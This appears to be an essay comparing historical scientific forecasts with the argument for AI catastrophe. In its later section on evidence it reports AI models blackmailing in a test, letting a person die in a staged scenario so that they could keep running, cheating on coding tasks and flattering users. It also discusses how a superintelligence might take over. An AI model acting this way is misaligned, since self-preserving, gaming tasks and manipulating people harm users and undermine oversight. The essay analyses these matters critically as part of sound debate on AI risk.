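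Some parts of a catastrophe forecast can be checked before the outcome is known, including how AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations and what governments do about them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the predictions in Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that the technical ones held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo thinks politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that people with excellent records on AI progress have much worse records on these subjects. Anyone who puts the unconditional chance of catastrophe above 90 percent has to be right about both kinds of prediction, because they are assuming that nobody will stop AI development or make it safe.

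## When theory has justified confidence about something new

Scientists have sometimes been nearly sure of something nobody had ever seen, based on little more than theory, and been right. If the argument for AI catastrophe resembles theirs, the poor average record of confident forecasts matters less. But theory has also misled equally able scientists, so we need to know what distinguished the successes from the failures.

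### Predictions that held up

In the early 1840s, Uranus was slightly away from the position that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and used the discrepancy to calculate where that planet must be. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at that spot and found Neptune the same night, less than one degree from the predicted position. In England, John Couch Adams had independently reached a similar but less accurate answer.

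Le Verrier put Neptune about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but the real figure is about 30. This did little harm, because the heavier, more distant planet he predicted would have pulled on Uranus in much the same way, and Galle only needed to know where to point his telescope. Le Verrier also had good reason to trust Newton's law, which had described the orbits of other planets very well for more than a century.

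Physicists at Los Alamos had to be right about a far more dangerous question, whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough heat to ignite the air next to it, and so on around the world. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Emil Konopinski calculated that it could not, and Hans Bethe and Edward Teller confirmed this before the first test in 1945. Bethe (1946) told the public that its concern about such chain reactions was "very well taken". In August 1946, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a report that also considered hydrogen bombs.

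Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it when electrons radiate, so a fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another. The three physicists therefore exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for instance by assuming nuclei reacted every time they collided hard enough. Even with these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

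The margin was not huge. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 as the temperature rose, which the report called its "only disquieting feature". But for the atmosphere to burn, the physicists also had to be wrong about two other obstacles. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters could heat enough air to such a temperature. With a bomb that big, electrons would pass extra energy to the light around them, which would cool the air further.

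They still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at another American weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together, raised similar fears. Critics worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Another fear was that it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. The general reply is that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years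 without destroying the Moon or the stars.

Ord and colleagues describe how physicists had to repair this argument. Debris from a cosmic-ray collision moves so fast that it might pass harmlessly through a planet, while a head-on collision in a machine could leave slow debris that stays. Then in 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, since nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. By then, an American collider had been running for five years on a safety report with this flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which supported the report's conclusion despite its faulty reasoning.

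In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments about black holes, each of which applies if the previous one fails:

- Several different physical theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they don't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have left charged black holes trapped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
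- If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, cosmic rays would still have left some inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole able to eat the Earth before its natural end would have eaten those stars too, and astronomers can see very old ones.

The dense stars also get around Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, because people would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

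The history of the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider is less impressive than its final form. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that this collider might. CERN, which runs it, then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory expressed doubts in 2004. The conclusion stayed the same each time the reasons changed, and CERN's John Ellis called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". Most of the people who assessed the risk worked for CERN or had other ties to it.

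Collier made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's changing reasons for expecting alien values. The collider case shows that a conclusion can be right even if several arguments for it were bad. But physicists' confidence was justified by the 2008 argument, not by their having believed the conclusion all along.

The collider has run since 2008 and has destroyed only some of its own magnets. One magnet burst in a 2007 test because engineers had missed a simple imbalance of forces in four design reviews. Ord and colleagues thought the safety report should not settle the question. If people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and the report has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flawed report would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good argument for a figure that low.

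### Predictions that failed

Le Verrier used his method again in 1859. Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, so he proposed unseen matter closer to the Sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan. Some even reported seeing it, but it does not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier had applied the same trusted law to the same kind of discrepancy both times, but only his first prediction was right. Nobody in 1859 could have known that the law was slightly inaccurate so near the Sun.

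Lord Kelvin's age for the Earth was wrong by far more. He assumed that the planet began as molten rock at a temperature T and has been cooling by conduction ever since. The rate G at which the ground gets warmer with depth then falls as the planet ages, which gives:

age = T² ÷ (π × κ × G²)

Here κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. In 1862 Kelvin set T at 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit, G at one degree per 50 feet and κ at 400 square feet a year, and got an age of nearly 100 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million, and later narrowed it to between 20 and 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times the top of his final range.

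Ord and colleagues, like most accounts, attribute Kelvin's underestimate of the Earth's age to radioactive heat, which he didn't know about. But adding that heat to his equation changes the answer fairly little. His larger error was assuming that heat moves through the whole interior as slowly as it does through surface rock. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more freely deep inside it, but he persuaded few people at the time.

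Kelvin also calculated how long the Sun could shine on the energy of its own contraction, and again got tens of millions of years. The two calculations seemed to support each other, but the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about. Kelvin had made an exception in 1862 for energy "sources now unknown to us", and he should have given it more weight.

Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb thought only the lithium-6 in its fuel would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, much faster than they expected, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of about 6. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

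Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb and not about the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times what its designers had predicted. In the nitrogen report, energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of 1.6, so an error as large as Castle Bravo's would have removed one of the three obstacles to burning the atmosphere, though the other two would have remained. The Castle Bravo error also made the test more dangerous than expected, which supports the pessimists' view that surprises in a new technology can be bad.

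The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a well-known failed forecast of disaster in *The Population Bomb* (1968). "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," he wrote, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programs. He included scenarios of how this might happen but said that none would come true as written, so he too claimed to know the outcome without knowing how it would come about. There were terrible famines, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted new varieties, and the world's population has more than doubled since the book came out.

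Quirk also gives the example of people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades. Quirk thinks they were right about the danger but wrong about humanity's ability to "decide not to die".

### What the successes had in common

The table sets out what supported each prediction and what would have been enough to make it false.

| Prediction | Nearest test of the theory | Enough to make it false | Result |
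|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Orbits of the other planets | Another cause of Uranus's motion | Right |
| Vulcan | Orbits of the other planets | Another cause of Mercury's motion | Wrong |
| Bombs won't ignite the air | Known physics, with worst-case reaction rates | Three separate mistakes | Right |
| The collider won't make a deadly black hole | Cosmic rays striking dense stars | Failure of three arguments | Right so far |
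| Earth is 20 to 40 million years old | Heat flow in surface rock | Heat moving differently deep down | Wrong |
| Castle Bravo yields 6 megatons | Earlier bombs with other fuels | One neglected reaction | Wrong |
| Famine kills hundreds of millions | Past growth of populations and harvests | Harvests growing faster | Wrong |

We can't estimate a success rate from seven famous cases, but they show that a well-tested theory is not enough to justify confidence, since the failed prediction of the planet Vulcan rested on one. It is also easier to judge in hindsight whether a theory was tested under similar enough conditions. Astronomers thought Mercury was similar enough to the other planets, and Kelvin thought the deep Earth was similar enough to surface rock.

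The two predictions that could survive a serious mistake did better than Kelvin's. The nitrogen report left room for error and identified further obstacles to a runaway reaction, and the collider's defenders had separate arguments that relied on different physics. Kelvin's calculation about the Sun was less useful because it didn't support his assumption about heat inside the Earth and contained a large error of its own.

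Both of these more robust predictions were that a disaster would not happen. Also, a prediction doesn't change how nitrogen nuclei behave, but farmers, scientists and governments respond to a forecast of famine, so Ehrlich had to predict their responses too.

### Predicting the end without the path

Pessimists put most weight on another feature, that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes watching Garry Kasparov, who had recently retired as the world's top chess player, play an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict any of Kasparov's moves, but can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know any of the turns in advance and still be sure of arriving.

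He and Soares apply this to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. They couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but "it would be easy for us to predict the winner". They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict but its success in achieving its goals becomes easier to predict. In *Resources for Part II*, they say the takeover story in their book isn't a prediction, because any particular story quickly becomes unlikely as details are added. They expect the outcome to be more predictable because "many paths lead to the same destination".

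Chess programs and drivers reach a predictable end because they steer toward it, but other processes do so without any steering. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* gives the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that an atom-sized error in the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce and exceeds two centimeters after 12 bounces, yet the ball still ends up at the bottom. The ice cube melting in hot water, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is another process with a predictable end and no steering.

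The case for AI catastrophe needs both kinds of prediction. Yudkowsky says he can predict Kasparov's victory because he knows what Kasparov wants, and the airport example also requires knowing that the friend wants to get there. But pessimists say nobody can know what a superintelligence will want, so the chess comparison supports only the claim that it would achieve its goals, whatever they are. To predict that this would be fatal for people, pessimists need an argument more like the ice cube example. MIRI makes one when it argues that "most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us".

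Chess is an unusually easy game to forecast. Its rules never change, one player's win is the other's loss, and the players start with equal forces. Chess players have also recorded enormous numbers of past games, which the standard rating system turns into a forecast. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 91 percent, and a gap of 800 gives 99 percent. Nobody has a rating scale for conflicts between AI systems and humanity, or any past conflicts from which to build one. Starting positions matter too, since a grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time can beat the strongest programs. In a conflict with an AI, people would start out controlling nearly everything, including the computers it runs on, and perhaps with other AI systems on their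 side. An AI might also choose to bargain rather than fight, which chess doesn't allow.

Pessimists can answer that the lack of fixed rules favors the smarter side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose to technology nobody knew was possible, as the Aztecs did when they faced guns. This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to win a fight, and Quirk agrees that one could defeat humanity. But Quirk is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve its makers. The chess comparison assumes an opponent who is trying to win.

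The ice cube analogy has a different weakness. Physicists can predict that an ice cube will melt because nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules are melted ones, and collisions shuffle the molecules without favoring the frozen arrangements. Most possible aims may also be bad for people, but training doesn't pick an aim at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger segyges describes a 2024 cognitive science paper with a claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. According to the paper, a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, far too many for a machine to learn. But chatbots hold such conversations every day, because nearly all of those possibilities are nonsense and the sensible ones resemble each other.

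That doesn't prove that training gives AI systems good aims, and MIRI is right that it's a fallacy to assume good and bad outcomes are equally likely because we don't know the specifics. But as with misdialed telephone numbers, we can't infer how likely a bad outcome is from the number of bad possibilities.

Even an easy call can fail. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who in 1972 survived the breakup of an airliner about 10 kilometers up. Her survival hardly affects a 90 percent forecast that someone will die in such a fall, since people who fall from that height almost always die. But we know this from the record of other falls, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligence.

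### How the argument for AI catastrophe compares

The argument clearly lacks a quantitative theory that has passed tests on similar cases. Le Verrier told Galle where in the sky to look for Neptune, but pessimists don't predict how often an AI trained in a certain way will misbehave. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. All three work at an AI company that its critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer, but their complaint is mostly fair.

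Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence from existing systems. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, and several models chose to let a person die in a staged scenario so that they could keep running. Other models cheated on programming tasks, flattered users or fed their delusions, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares say such behavior is to be expected if AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviors, and that AI systems rarely behave this way. Neither side predicted how often such behavior would occur, so these examples do little to show which theory is better.

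The pessimists' closest historical test is their comparison of AI training to human evolution. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could shape people's motives only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts all the connections in an AI's network. They think training is more like a child learning from its culture, and that culture predicts the child's values quite well. If they are right, pessimists are extrapolating from a case that is too different, much as Kelvin did when he assumed that the deep Earth conducted heat like surface rock. Pessimists could reply that children also differ from AIs because they start with human brains, so both sides may be relying on a case too distant from AI training.

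The argument has a wide margin for error on one point, since people would need very large advantages to survive a superintelligent AI that was free to act against them. The claim that the AI's aims will be bad has no comparable margin. The Los Alamos physicists tested their conclusion against an unfavorable assumption, that nitrogen was as reactive as it could be, and the conclusion held. A pessimist who did the same would assume that training works as well as moderates hope and that governments act as sensibly as moderates expect, and would still have to show that catastrophe follows. Few pessimists argue this way, since most agree that good enough alignment or a lasting halt would save humanity.

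Pessimists also have several arguments, but if one fails, the others don't replace it as they do in the collider case. If black holes fail to evaporate, the dense stars still show that the Earth is safe. If training turns out to give AI systems acceptable aims, the arguments about having only one try and about an AI's power to win don't show that people are in danger. An argument about people misusing AI could still show this, but Soares's 2022 figure excluded misuse.

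The most disputed point is whether the conclusion is independent of details. It probably doesn't matter much which weapon a hostile superintelligence would use, or which of many inhuman aims it had. Lawfare's three open questions are harder to dismiss as details, and the chess comparison bears on only one of them, whether a misaligned AI would win. The other two are how hard alignment is, which depends on how training works, and what happens before the first superhuman system, which depends on what people do, as the famines Ehrlich predicted did. Unlike the unconditional forecast, the conditional claim avoids much of this dependence on people, and in that respect it is more like a prediction in physics.

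Forecasts that AI will be safe have the same weaknesses. No company has a tested theory that predicts what a superintelligence would want, or a set of independent safety arguments like the one for the collider. Barnett and colleagues point out that chatbots have become much more controllable as developers fixed one problem after another, but those systems were too weak to take over the world.
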